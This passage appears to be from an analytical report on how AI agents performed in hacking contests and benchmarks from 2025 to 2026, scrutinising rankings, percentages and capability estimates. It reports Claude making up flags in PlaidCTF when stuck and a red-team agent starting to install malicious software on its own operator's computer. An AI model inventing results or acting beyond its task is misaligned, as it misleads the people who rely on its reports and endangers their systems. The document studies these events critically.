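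Hack The Box's yearly Cyber Apocalypse contest, held from 21 to 26 March 2025, was a much broader test, with 62 challenges in 11 categories. About two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with a remote machine. Petrov and Volkov count 8,129 registered teams, of which 3,994 were active. Two of the AI teams from the earlier contest entered four agents between them.

| Agent | Challenges solved | Place |
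|---|---:|---:|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

Palisade's Claude Code had nearly matched CAI the week before, but this time it solved only a quarter as many challenges. Petrov and Volkov attribute the low score to their own software, which they had not designed to work with remote machines. The score is therefore poor evidence of what the underlying model could do.

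CAI's makers again stopped their agent after three hours, when it had 30 of the 77 flags (some challenges had more than one) and ranked 22nd. It fell to 859th as other teams played on for days. The early rank overstates its performance, because many teams had probably barely started, and the final rank compares three hours of work with up to five days.

CAI might have struggled with the remaining challenges even with more time. In an earlier exercise on Hack The Box's practice site, it beat the fastest human on 15 of 18 short puzzles but on only one of 11 "machines", whole computers that a player must break into through several linked steps.

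CAI's makers also calculated that it was 346 times as fast as people on the short puzzles. That figure is misleading because about 95% of the human time came from three very easy puzzles that went unsolved for days.

### What the percentages count

Petrov and Volkov describe the best results as top 5% in AI vs Humans and top 10% in Cyber Apocalypse. These percentages count every team that registered, and the percentile rankings are worse when only active teams are counted.

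| Contest | CAI's place | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI vs Humans | 20 | 20 / 403 = 5.0% | 20 / 158 = 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | 859 / 8,129 = 10.6% | 859 / 3,994 = 21.5% |

Petrov and Volkov give the Cyber Apocalypse figures as 10% and 21%, which rounds both in the agent's favour.

The two ways of counting differ so much because 61% of the teams registered for AI vs Humans, and 51% of those registered for Cyber Apocalypse, solved nothing. React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, yet it finished ahead of 61% of registered teams and only 20% of active ones.

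### Anthropic's seven entries

Anthropic's entries covered a wider range of difficulty, from a contest for school pupils to the qualifier for DEF CON's final.

| Date in 2025 | Contest | Claude's place | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Western CCDC qualifier | 10th of 28 | Not applicable |
| 7–17 March | picoCTF | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| 14–16 March | AI vs Humans | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
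| 28 March | Western CCDC regional | 6th of 9 | Not applicable |
| 4 April | PlaidCTF | Not reported | 0 |
| 12–14 April | DEF CON qualifier | Not reported | 0 |
| 24–26 June | Airbnb's contest | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes how casually some of these entries began. Keane Lucas, of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, was in a hotel when he realised picoCTF had started. He pasted the first puzzle into Claude's ordinary chat page and downloaded a tool Claude needed, and Claude solved the puzzle.

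Claude finished picoCTF in the top 3% of registered teams and the top 5% of the 6,533 active ones. Lucas worked through some of the puzzles by chatting with Claude, so the entry was not fully autonomous. Some of its opponents were probably using AI too. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF, describes changes in players' results that began in 2023 and identifies AI assistance as the most plausible main cause.

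Claude started AI vs Humans 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment, and it worked without help once he had launched it. It solved 11 puzzles in its first ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Measured from when each began, it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes, partly because several copies of Claude were working on different puzzles at once.

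Anthropic estimated that with an on-time start, Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. These can't both be true if Petrov and Volkov's table is right, since CAI came 20th and Palisade's Claude Code 21st.

The CCDC network-defence qualifier lasted eight hours and the regional contest lasted 16. Claude placed tenth in the qualifier and sixth of nine teams in the regional. The students in the regional had already qualified, so Claude's placing there may not be the weaker result. Anthropic reports that the red team's attacks in the regional disrupted the students' services more than they disrupted Claude's.

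The two placings are only a rough guide to how Claude compares with students, because the conditions were not equal. In the qualifier, the red team attacked Claude more lightly, and in the regional, the students had to defend physical equipment, such as security cameras, that Claude did not.

Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. About 70% of PlaidCTF teams also solved nothing, so a zero there is consistent with a wide range of abilities. The zero still shows that Claude was well below the strongest human teams, which could not be inferred from its picoCTF rank.

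### Thirteen solves in an hour, two in two days

Airbnb's contest was open only to invited teams of up to five people from leading technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Claude quickly solved the challenges within its reach and then made almost no progress, while human teams kept solving harder ones. At its opening pace, it would have solved every challenge in less than two and a half hours. If the contest had ended after an hour, Claude would have looked like one of the best teams. Its slowdown is also a reason to doubt that CAI would have held 22nd place in Cyber Apocalypse if its makers had let it continue.

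### Fish, philosophy and invented flags

Some of Claude's failures had little to do with hacking skill. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a contest lasting many hours produces far more text than that. So Anthropic had Claude summarize its progress whenever the window was nearly full, and a new copy of Claude then read the summary and continued.

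This generally worked, but it failed on one server in the western regional, which played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The animation filled Claude's context window, which triggered a summary. The new copy of Claude then lost track of the attempt to log on, so Claude never got into the server. Lucas told Axios that a person can stop the animation by pressing Control-C.

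In the CCDC qualifier, Claude eventually stopped working and began writing what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination", for reasons the company doesn't fully understand. The abstract of Lucas's DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), adds that Claude made up flags in PlaidCTF when it was stuck. Invented flags do little harm in a contest because the scoring system rejects them, but a false report that a company's network is secure could go unnoticed for much longer.

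In the CCDC qualifier, the people running Claude accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. They fixed this for the regional and gave copies of Claude specialised roles, such as securing machines or responding to break-ins. Anthropic says the better tools helped Claude manage a network of several machines and operating systems.

Tools also mattered in picoCTF. Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into the chat page by hand. It rose much faster when Claude had direct access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many standard hacking tools. The order of the puzzles may have affected these rates too. The human competitors had the same tools, so a test without those tools would have underestimated Claude.

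### An estimate of one hour

Petrov and Volkov also used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a time horizon. They couldn't do this with the AI vs Humans results because the best agents had solved nearly every challenge.

Petrov and Volkov took the human times from Hack The Box's records and found that the AI's chance of success fell to 50% on challenges that took people about an hour. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives the figure as about 78 minutes when the times come from the top 1% of human teams. Petrov and Volkov got roughly similar estimates using other groups of teams.

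According to the paper's abstract, agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant up to an hour. A 50% success rate isn't reliable, and METR warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

The human times include meals and sleep, which makes the tasks look longer than they were. But they leave out everyone who never submitted a flag, so hard challenges may look shorter than they would be for a typical participant. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, and acknowledges that including them would lengthen its estimates.

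The AI agents' results were incomplete too. CAI, which solved more challenges than the other three agents put together, ran for only three hours, and Palisade's agents were badly equipped for remote machines. Better-prepared agents with more time would probably have had a longer horizon.

Peters, a software engineer working independently, got a much lower figure that July (Peters 2025). Using METR's method on five sets of tasks, Peters found that the best models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take an expert six minutes.

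Much of this tenfold difference probably comes from the choice of human times. The recorded times in Peters' study all came from the first team to solve each puzzle in major contests. Peters estimated the other times, mostly with AI help. If the fastest team takes six minutes to solve a puzzle and the median participant takes an hour, both estimates could describe the same ability.

Peters also gave each model one attempt and at most 25 uses of its tools on the hardest tasks, while the contest agents had hours. The six-minute figure is therefore probably too low for a well-equipped agent. It still shows that "one hour" means little unless the reader knows whose time was measured.

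Even a perfect estimate would hide large differences between tasks. For example, a person can stop the aquarium animation in a second or two, but Claude couldn't stop it.

A later estimate had a firmer basis. Lyptus Research tested tasks with ten professional security experts and put the horizon of the best models in its 2026 study at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

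### Can a prize find hidden abilities?

Petrov and Volkov argue that open contests could reveal abilities that a developer's or safety group's own tests miss. They cite a case in which Meta's researchers reported that models succeeded on 5% of tests involving a common memory flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised the success rate to 100% with simple changes to the agent. An open contest lets many teams look for such changes at once, on new puzzles and against human opponents. Petrov and Volkov propose that governments and AI developers fund prizes for AI entries at some of the hundreds of hacking contests held each year.

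AI vs Humans only weakly supports this idea. Palisade's own Claude Code solved as many puzzles as the best outside entry, so Palisade would have reached almost the same conclusion without the outside teams. Cyber Apocalypse gives much stronger support, because Palisade's best agent solved five challenges while CAI solved 20. If Palisade had relied on its own agents there, it would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

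Palisade had more trouble attracting the right entrants than it had expected. It invited nine startups that were building hacking agents, thinking they would want to advertise a good result, but none accepted. CAI's makers came forward on their own. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the startups either didn't need public proof or could get it elsewhere, such as from bug bounty rankings.

The contests also gave CAI's makers little reason to show everything the agent could do. It earned $750 as the best AI entry in AI vs Humans, and they switched it off with 45 hours left. A prize for each additional challenge solved, or for solving one that no other AI had solved, would reveal more about the technology's limits.

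### What the organisers expected

Palisade chose the difficulty of AI vs Humans so that AI would solve about half the puzzles, based on its React&Plan agent's results on older ones. React&Plan solved 14 of the 20 (70%), so the estimate was about 20 percentage points too low even for the agent Palisade had tested. Luck could explain some of the gap, since an agent with an even chance on each puzzle would solve 14 or more about 6% of the time.

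The larger mistake was to treat one agent as representative of AI in general. The best entries solved 95%, including Palisade's own, which was made from a product anyone could use. Petrov and Volkov write that the results "wildly exceeded" their initial expectations.

Anthropic's researchers were also surprised by how well Claude did, according to Axios. But they correctly expected it to do badly in the DEF CON qualifier, because it had solved nothing in PlaidCTF eight days earlier. They deserve some credit for not becoming overconfident after picoCTF, though the prediction was easy and they published it only in August. They gave no probability, so the prediction can't be given a Brier score.

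Their reasoning was still sound, because a result from a contest of similar difficulty was a much better guide than Claude's best recent rank. But such a result could quickly become outdated as models improved. In August 2025, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's team, told Axios it was "really probable" that models would get much better at cybersecurity "in the very near future". He gave no number or date, but that November Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest contests.

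## August 2025 to December 2026: agents near the top of the scoreboard

Between August 2025 and the end of 2026, language-model agents reached the top of some open hacking contests. Human teams also began using the same agents, so contests that clearly set people against machines became rare. In most results, a person supervised the AI, some of its opponents also used AI, or both.

### NeuroGrid

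From 20 to 23 November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a much larger comparison than the one it had held with Palisade that March. Teams had 72 hours to solve 36 challenges. Hack The Box's own report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, counts 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having a human in the loop, so they were not strictly autonomous. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) describes one example of this. 0ca's agent came fifth among the AI entries, with 38 of the 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but started the agents, watched for when they stopped, and encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up. The encouragement contained no hacking knowledge, but without it an agent might have stopped for good.

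According to Hack The Box, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. It calculated this by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 2% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3, but the AI teams' overall rate is only about twice the human-only teams' rate.

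The AI teams' advantage looks smaller in the report's simpler figures. The 87 AI teams that solved at least one challenge solved 27% of the challenges on average, compared with 16% for the 441 human teams that did so. Including teams that attempted challenges but solved none, the averages are about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. Some of this gap probably reflects who entered, because a person who has built or configured a hacking agent is likely to be more committed than the average person who signs up for an online contest.

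AI teams' advantage over human teams shrank among stronger teams, from a ratio of 2.84 in the top quarter to 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. Hack The Box concludes that elite hackers already have much of the ability that AI gives to others. This may be true, but part of the narrowing occurs because the maximum possible ratio falls as human teams solve more challenges. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if AI teams solve them all. The top twentieth also includes only six of the 120 AI teams.

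The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human teams, which made an exceptional one more likely. But in late 2025 the strongest hackers could still solve three challenges that none of the AI teams' supervised agents could.

Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams also solved challenges about four times as fast as the human teams. For the whole field, Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster by median time, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. A few very slow solves could explain the difference. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training and urges employers in its report to train people to work with AI, so it had a commercial interest in finding that AI made teams much better without replacing them.

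CAI, the agent that came 20th in the March contest, won the top prize for AI teams. In the title of a paper, its makers call it "the world's top AI agent" for capture the flag. They have a product to promote, and the NeuroGrid results show only that CAI beat the other agents entered. As in March, the owners of some strong agents may not have entered them. CAI solved at most 32 challenges, while the best human team solved 36.

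### Second place for $96

In February 2026, Tang and colleagues published an experiment in which AI agents worked without human steering. During their campus contest, they ran four agents on the same 17 puzzles the human teams were solving. Each agent ran with three Claude models, which made 12 combinations. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, more than all but one of the human teams, and cost $96 in model fees.

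This second place is hypothetical, because the researchers put the agents on a separate scoreboard and picked the best combination afterwards. A real entrant would have had to choose one in advance. The choice might not have mattered much, though, since off-the-shelf Claude Code solved only one puzzle fewer than the best agent, a proprietary system.

| Agent | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
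|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU Agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved three puzzles with one agent and 12 with another. Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model, solved no more than three with any agent. Someone who tested Sonnet 4.5 only with the Cybench agent would have concluded that it was no better than Haiku 3.5 with Claude Code.

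The best agent failed some puzzles for reasons that had little to do with hacking ability. One puzzle was a program that opened a window and revealed the flag when the player typed the right password. The agent's computer had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent used up its budget trying to make it run.

The researchers then asked the agent's developers to revisit the five puzzles it had failed, this time with occasional human help. On the password puzzle, a person told the agent to read the program's code instead of running it, gave it a list of passwords that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and suggested that it inspect more of the code. The agent then found the flag.

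With help, the agent solved two of the five puzzles and raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. The two were worth 800 points together, so one must have been an easy 300-point puzzle. The result shows that the agent sometimes needed little help, but it was not a fair win over the human teams because the developers knew where their agent had failed.

Of the 95 people in the contest, 41 joined the study and had access to an AI assistant. After the contest, they expected AI to solve fewer puzzles than they had predicted beforehand, and they complained of flawed reasoning and code that didn't work. Meanwhile, an agent working alone outscored most of the teams. People who judge AI by chatting with it may therefore underestimate what an agent can do, which is a problem for forecasts based on experts' impressions.

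### A coordinator for the agents

A team that ran several language models at once won the 2026 contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Include Security, explains how the system worked. GPT-5.4-mini quickly solved the easiest challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked slowly on problems that needed more reasoning. Another model coordinated the agents, passing useful discoveries between them and prompting any that seemed stuck to continue.

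0ca had done part of this job by hand at NeuroGrid a few months earlier. A coordinator can do it for every challenge at once, without breaks.

The contest broke ties by speed, and Include Security says the mixture of models made the team consistently the fastest. The win is therefore good evidence that agents could solve these challenges quickly, but weaker evidence that they could solve any that their closest human rivals couldn't.

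### Claude on both sides

Anthropic continued to enter Claude in CCDC, the network-defence competition for students. In March 2026, two of its research fellows fielded a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in the western regional. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), a red-team member's account, calls it probably the first all-AI team to play in a live, sanctioned competition. But Claude had already played in the same regional a year earlier, finishing sixth of nine.

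A team of up to 32 Claude agents then played in the national final in April. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that Anthropic's employees gave the agents little help. The agents finished seventh of 11 teams. The other ten teams each had eight students and had won a regional contest. Dakota State University came first.

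Claude finished ahead of four regional champions, which looks like clear progress since 2025. But the conditions weren't equal, because two security professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. A different pair might have done more or less damage.

Cowen and Anderson also relied heavily on Claude Code. While Cowen was away, one of his agents noticed that a defending team had installed new software. It found the software's default password in a database, broke into the machine and shared the password with the other agents. The defenders were presumably the AI team, since Cowen was attacking that team. If so, Claude exploited a default password that another instance of Claude had failed to change.

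The attackers' agents also made mistakes. Dan Borges, another member of the red team, had agents plant malicious software on the students' machines. One agent started installing it on Borges's own computer as a way to find out what it did. Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and tried to catch serious errors. The red team's success therefore shows what experts could do with agents in 2026, but it is poor evidence of what the agents would have done alone.

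### Codegate and the Hack The Box benchmark

Codegate, an international contest in South Korea, drew 3,333 people from 88 countries in 2026. At the Seoul final on 23–24 July, an entry billed as an "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that it was the first AI entry in a Korean final, and treats the result as a sign that AI still couldn't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems.

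The same article attributes the winning team's success to the way it combined several AI models. The AI hacker was therefore competing against at least one team of people who also used AI. Its 18th-place finish doesn't show whether it lost to human judgement, better use of AI, or both.

A similar problem affects Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, which is a contest despite its name. In 2026, teams could register separate accounts for their agents, and 54 teams did. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had such an account, as did 33 of the top 100. That works out to 68% of the top 25 and 21% of the next 75.

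Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused their success. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. That share may understate AI's contribution, because a player who got a solution from a chatbot and submitted the flag from a personal account would presumably count as human.

In this contest, the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to fifteen in 2026. The median solve also came sooner, at 13.8 hours into the contest compared with 26 hours in 2024. Agents working on many challenges from the start would produce this pattern, but so could the other changes between editions.

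### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

Walker's 2014 prediction that a machine would soon win "the world series of hacking" most naturally refers to the DEF CON final. That final is still the closest contest to the test early forecasters had in mind, and human teams won it in both 2025 and 2026. The table combines results from CTFtime (2025) and Georgia Tech. Different groups ran the two finals, so points aren't comparable between years.

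| Place | August 2025 | Points | August 2026 | Points |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Maple Mallard Magistrates | 976,068 | Blue Water | 578,103 |
| 2 | Blue Water | 837,676 | 0x4b52 | 454,797 |
| 3 | SuperDiceCode | 541,693 | SuperDiceCodeLovers | 425,686 |

Maple Mallard Magistrates includes PPP, which beat Mayhem and the other human teams in 2016. The team's 2025 title was its fourth in a row, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*. In 2026 its members, a group of more than 30 students and alumni (UBC, 2026), organised the contest instead of playing. That gave Blue Water, which had finished second three times, a chance to win.

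AI played a visible but small part in the 2025 final. A member of Blue Water brought an AI tool that solved one challenge in record time, which the organisers acknowledged at the closing ceremony. Luna Tong, another member of the team, told Georgia Tech that "we were initially surprised the tool worked so well". Include Security counts two challenges in the final that teams solved with major help from language models. All 12 finalists on CTFtime's scoreboard appear to be human teams. Shellphish, which had brought its own machine in 2016, came 11th.

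The 2026 DEF CON qualifier took place online on 22–24 May and attracted 686 teams. UFSCar CloudLabs' *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), written by members of a Brazilian team that came 28th, reports that the rules allowed AI as long as people led the work. If so, a fully autonomous entry would have been ineligible. Anthropic reports that Claude entered the 2025 qualifier and solved nothing, but because of the 2026 rule, the scoreboard can't show how much agents had improved since then.

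The Brazilian team had about 73 participants, and its account of one puzzle shows what human-led work involved. The organisers supplied photographs of paper strips bearing pieces of network messages supposedly carried by pigeons. People spent much of the night typing in the characters by hand. An administrator's eight-character login code was missing from the strips, but a former student realised that the team could use the message's checksum, a number calculated from the entire message, to narrow down the missing characters.

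The calculation also required the exact second the server sent the message. The first guesses were wrong. Another player then asked an agent, which worked out the time from clues in the other messages. People did the rest of the work, but this step was crucial because it reduced about 4.3 billion possible codes to 34,800, few enough to try.

On another puzzle, a recording of radio signals, an agent found a tidy pattern that seemed to fit the data. The team took it seriously for a while, but it was wrong, and they didn't solve the puzzle during the contest.

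Georgia Tech's account of the 2026 final mentions neither AI nor an autonomous entry. The challenges included protecting a 1994 web browser and programming in a language made of bird emojis. Each of the top three teams included Georgia Tech students or alumni, so none was a machine playing alone. Autonomous agents competed at DEF CON that week in a separate contest, AI Village's HalCTF, where teams of up to five people each submitted a packaged agent to play against other agents.

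A team of staff from the security company AUTOCRYPT, using AI, also won a smaller contest there, in car hacking. The company's press release reports that the team beat 83 others and solved every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available (AUTOCRYPT, 2026). AUTOCRYPT sells AI-powered security analysis, and the result doesn't show how much of the work the AI did and how much the human experts did.

DEF CON therefore offers no clean result for an autonomous agent in either year. The nearest substitute is Include Security's judgement in April 2026 that AI couldn't solve most challenges by itself at DEF CON or hxp, a similarly difficult contest. Include Security added that agents had apparently solved the cryptography challenges at hxp in December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two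 of OpenAI's GPT-6 models have beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built.

### The missing human baseline

In 2016, it was clear which entry was the machine. PPP's players used automatic tools, but none of them read a puzzle, formed a plan and carried it out. By 2026, a human team could be a group of experts working by hand, experts supervising dozens of agents, or a beginner who let one agent do nearly everything.

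When human teams also use agents, an autonomous agent's rank is hard to interpret, even if nobody breaks the rules. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 40 challenges and ten human teams solve more, so it comes 11th. A year later, an improved version solves 34, but 50 teams now run similar agents and solve another one or two challenges themselves, so it comes 51st. A forecaster who tracked only the rank would think that machines were losing ground, although the agent had improved.

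An AI-assisted team's rank doesn't show how much of the work was done by people and how much by the AI. A software engineer who posts as kafkasl and had no cybersecurity experience used a coding agent to compete in a beginners' contest at a trade show in Barcelona. kafkasl later reviewed the 24 messages sent to steer the agent and judged that about four had made things worse. The agent solved the last two phases without help.

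Tang and colleagues found something similar in their campus contest. Some participants who knew little about hacking but were skilled with AI scored competitively, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few puzzles. Participants rated their own expertise and the groups were small, so the study can't show how much each skill contributed. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the scoreboard ranked people by hacking skill alone.

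### Is the open contest dead?

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026) states this doubt most strongly. Its author had won Australia's largest contest several times and competed in one of the world's leading teams. The author dates the decisive change to Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve almost every medium-difficulty challenge and some hard ones. A team could write a program that started a copy of Claude on every challenge, leave it running for an hour, and then work on the challenges it hadn't solved.

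Teams that refused to do this were at a disadvantage however skilled they were. The author thinks GPT-5.5 made matters worse, because the result came to depend on how much computing time a team could afford.

Debono (2026) explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* why the usual scoring rule makes this problem severe. In a Jeopardy-style contest, a team either solves a challenge or doesn't, and every team that solves it gets credit. Once agents can solve nearly everything, many teams finish close to the maximum, and the remaining differences may come from an agent's lucky guess or a larger budget. OtterSec, the security company Debono works for, reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking.

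Some players reply that the hardest finals, such as DEF CON's, still require human skill. The essay's author accepts this but points out that teams have to get through easier qualifiers first. If agents can solve most of a qualifier, some of the people who would play best in the final may not qualify.

Another reply compares language models to chess engines, which people train with and which haven't ruined chess. The author answers that chess players may not consult an engine during a match. A third reply is that beginners can still learn from the puzzles. The author answers that beginners also need to see themselves climb the scoreboard, and that they no longer do when others use AI heavily. This, the author argues, gives them a reason to use AI before they have learned the skills it replaces.

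The essay relies mainly on the author's experience and on the absence of well-known teams from the 2026 rankings. Experienced players leave for other reasons too, so the absences are weak evidence. The rise in complete solutions at Hack The Box's contest fits the argument but has several possible causes.

There is also evidence that expertise still matters. At NeuroGrid, the best human team solved four more challenges than the best AI team, and at DEF CON the leading teams finished well apart. "Dead" is too strong a word for contests like these. But a team can gain dozens of places on an ordinary online scoreboard by running more agents, so it is hard to dispute that such scoreboards no longer rank human skill reliably.

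### Divisions without AI

Some organisers have responded by separating people from agents. UMassCTF gave its regular and "Old Fashioned" divisions identical challenges. It chose not to make players install monitoring software, which it considered invasive. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of language models and listed those teams on a "humans only" scoreboard. sylvie (2026) points out in *ritsec 2026* that players had little reason to lie, because the scoreboard carried no prizes. RITSEC's 2026 contest, which sylvie helped run, was stricter. It banned the use of language models to solve challenges and policed the ban.

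LakeCTF's ban covered even autocomplete in programming software. The organisers argued that the best way to win a contest had become to improve one's agents rather than learn to hack. Luca Di Bartolomeo, one of the contest's founders, told EPFL that "everyone really enjoyed going 'back to basics'". Players who dislike such bans may have stayed away, so this suggests that some people want human-only contests, but not necessarily that most do.

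Organizers of defensive contests have faced the same choice. In Boss of the SOC, run by the software company Splunk, players investigate records of a simulated attack. Meyerovich and Breda report in *Breaking BOTS* that their agents solved most of the contest in under ten minutes, although it normally takes people a full day. They say such contests began prohibiting agents after the pair announced their results.

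A ban on AI is much easier to enforce in a room than online. DEF CON finals already include live rounds, which narrowed the leaders' advantage in 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Debono proposes live rounds without AI, in which players share their screens and the fastest solution wins. These rounds would show what a person could do unaided, but they would favour quick workers over those better at long, difficult problems.

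### Harder puzzles and different games

Organisers who allow AI can try to write challenges that are hard for agents. At a final in Singapore in April 2026, 50 players had six hours to solve five challenges in person. Some of the organisers told uzyn (2026, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*) that they had worked hard to stop models such as Claude Opus and Mythos from solving the challenges easily. Holding the final in person also let them set challenges that wouldn't work online.

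Tang and colleagues suggest a more specific method, based on the failures they observed. Organisers could require long interactions with complicated software, such as moving through several browser pages or waiting for a service to change state. People could manage such tasks if the instructions were clear. But the tasks exploit weaknesses in agents' tools that developers can fix, so people's advantage may not last. *The CTF scene is dead* also warns that puzzles aimed at defeating AI often become guessing exercises. The Brazilian team made a similar complaint about DEF CON's radio puzzle, whose solution contradicted its accompanying story.

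Debono doubts that puzzle writers can keep up with new models, and would rather change the scoring. In June 2026, Debono ran a challenge based on a first-person shooter. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat one another. No single discovery finished the challenge, because a team could always find a better tactic. One player noticed a weakness in a rival's bot and waited in the right spot to exploit it.

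People could use AI in this game, but the result still depended partly on their choices. Debono admits that it isn't clear how to make similar challenges in cryptography or web hacking, and that players who study the scoring system may gain more than those who study the software. Attack-defence contests have the second problem too, as Mechanical Phish showed in 2016 when its patching strategy lost it points. OtterSec has set aside $100,000 to fund experiments with other formats.

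A few contests now make agents part of the subject. The student contest iCTF added "agentic challenges" in March 2026, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). In the 2025 language-model contest run by Xi and colleagues, creativity counted for 50% of the score, solved challenges for 30%, and the final presentation for 20%. Judges could therefore reward a well-designed agent that had solved little. This scoring makes sense for teaching, but it makes a team's rank a poor measure of what its agent can do.

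Human-only contests could help with measurement as well as fairness. Organisers could supervise the players, give autonomous agents the same puzzles on a separate scoreboard, and compare the results, much as Tang and colleagues did but with human teams that had no AI. The agents would have to run before anyone published solutions, because an agent with web access could otherwise look up the answers.

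## 2024 to December 2026: benchmarks and cyber ranges as a check on contest results

Contest ranks became harder to interpret once human teams began using agents. A model's benchmark score doesn't depend on the tools other competitors use, but benchmarks have other weaknesses.

### Turning old puzzles into a benchmark

The best-known hacking benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built it at Stanford University and gave each puzzle its own isolated software environment, where an agent received a short description, some files and a Kali Linux machine. If a puzzle involved attacking a server, the agent's copy of the files contained a fake flag and only the server had the real one.

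The researchers also wrote a program to solve each task, to prove that it could be solved. Old puzzles often no longer work. Another group found faults, such as missing files, in 26 of the 210 puzzles it prepared from an older benchmark, NYU CTF Bench. Every model fails a broken puzzle, so such faults make AI look less capable than it is.

Contest organisers assign points before anyone has played, so points are partly a guess about difficulty. Zhang, Perry and colleagues instead measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An ordinary professional would usually need much longer than the fastest team in a large contest.

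In the original tests, each of eight models had one attempt per task and could take at most 15 actions, with only the last three kept in memory. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less, and none that had taken longer.

The researchers also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contained the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of these questions correctly but solved only 10% of the tasks without the questions to guide it, so it could often work out parts of a solution that it couldn't complete.

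### From 17.5% to 100%

In the table below, the scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from TakeoverBench, a site that tracks benchmark results. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and later models come from *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | Score | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | 40 | One |
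| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with extra tools | June 2024 | 20% | 40 | Best of three |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | 40 | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | 40 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | 35 | Average of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% | 35 | Average of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | 35 | Average of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 | Average of 10 |

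The rise is real, but the table exaggerates how sudden it was. Anthropic left out five tasks that its infrastructure couldn't run. If Opus 4.5 had failed all five, its score would have been 78% instead of 89%. Anthropic also used its own agent, which may explain some of the jump from 55% to 89% in two months.

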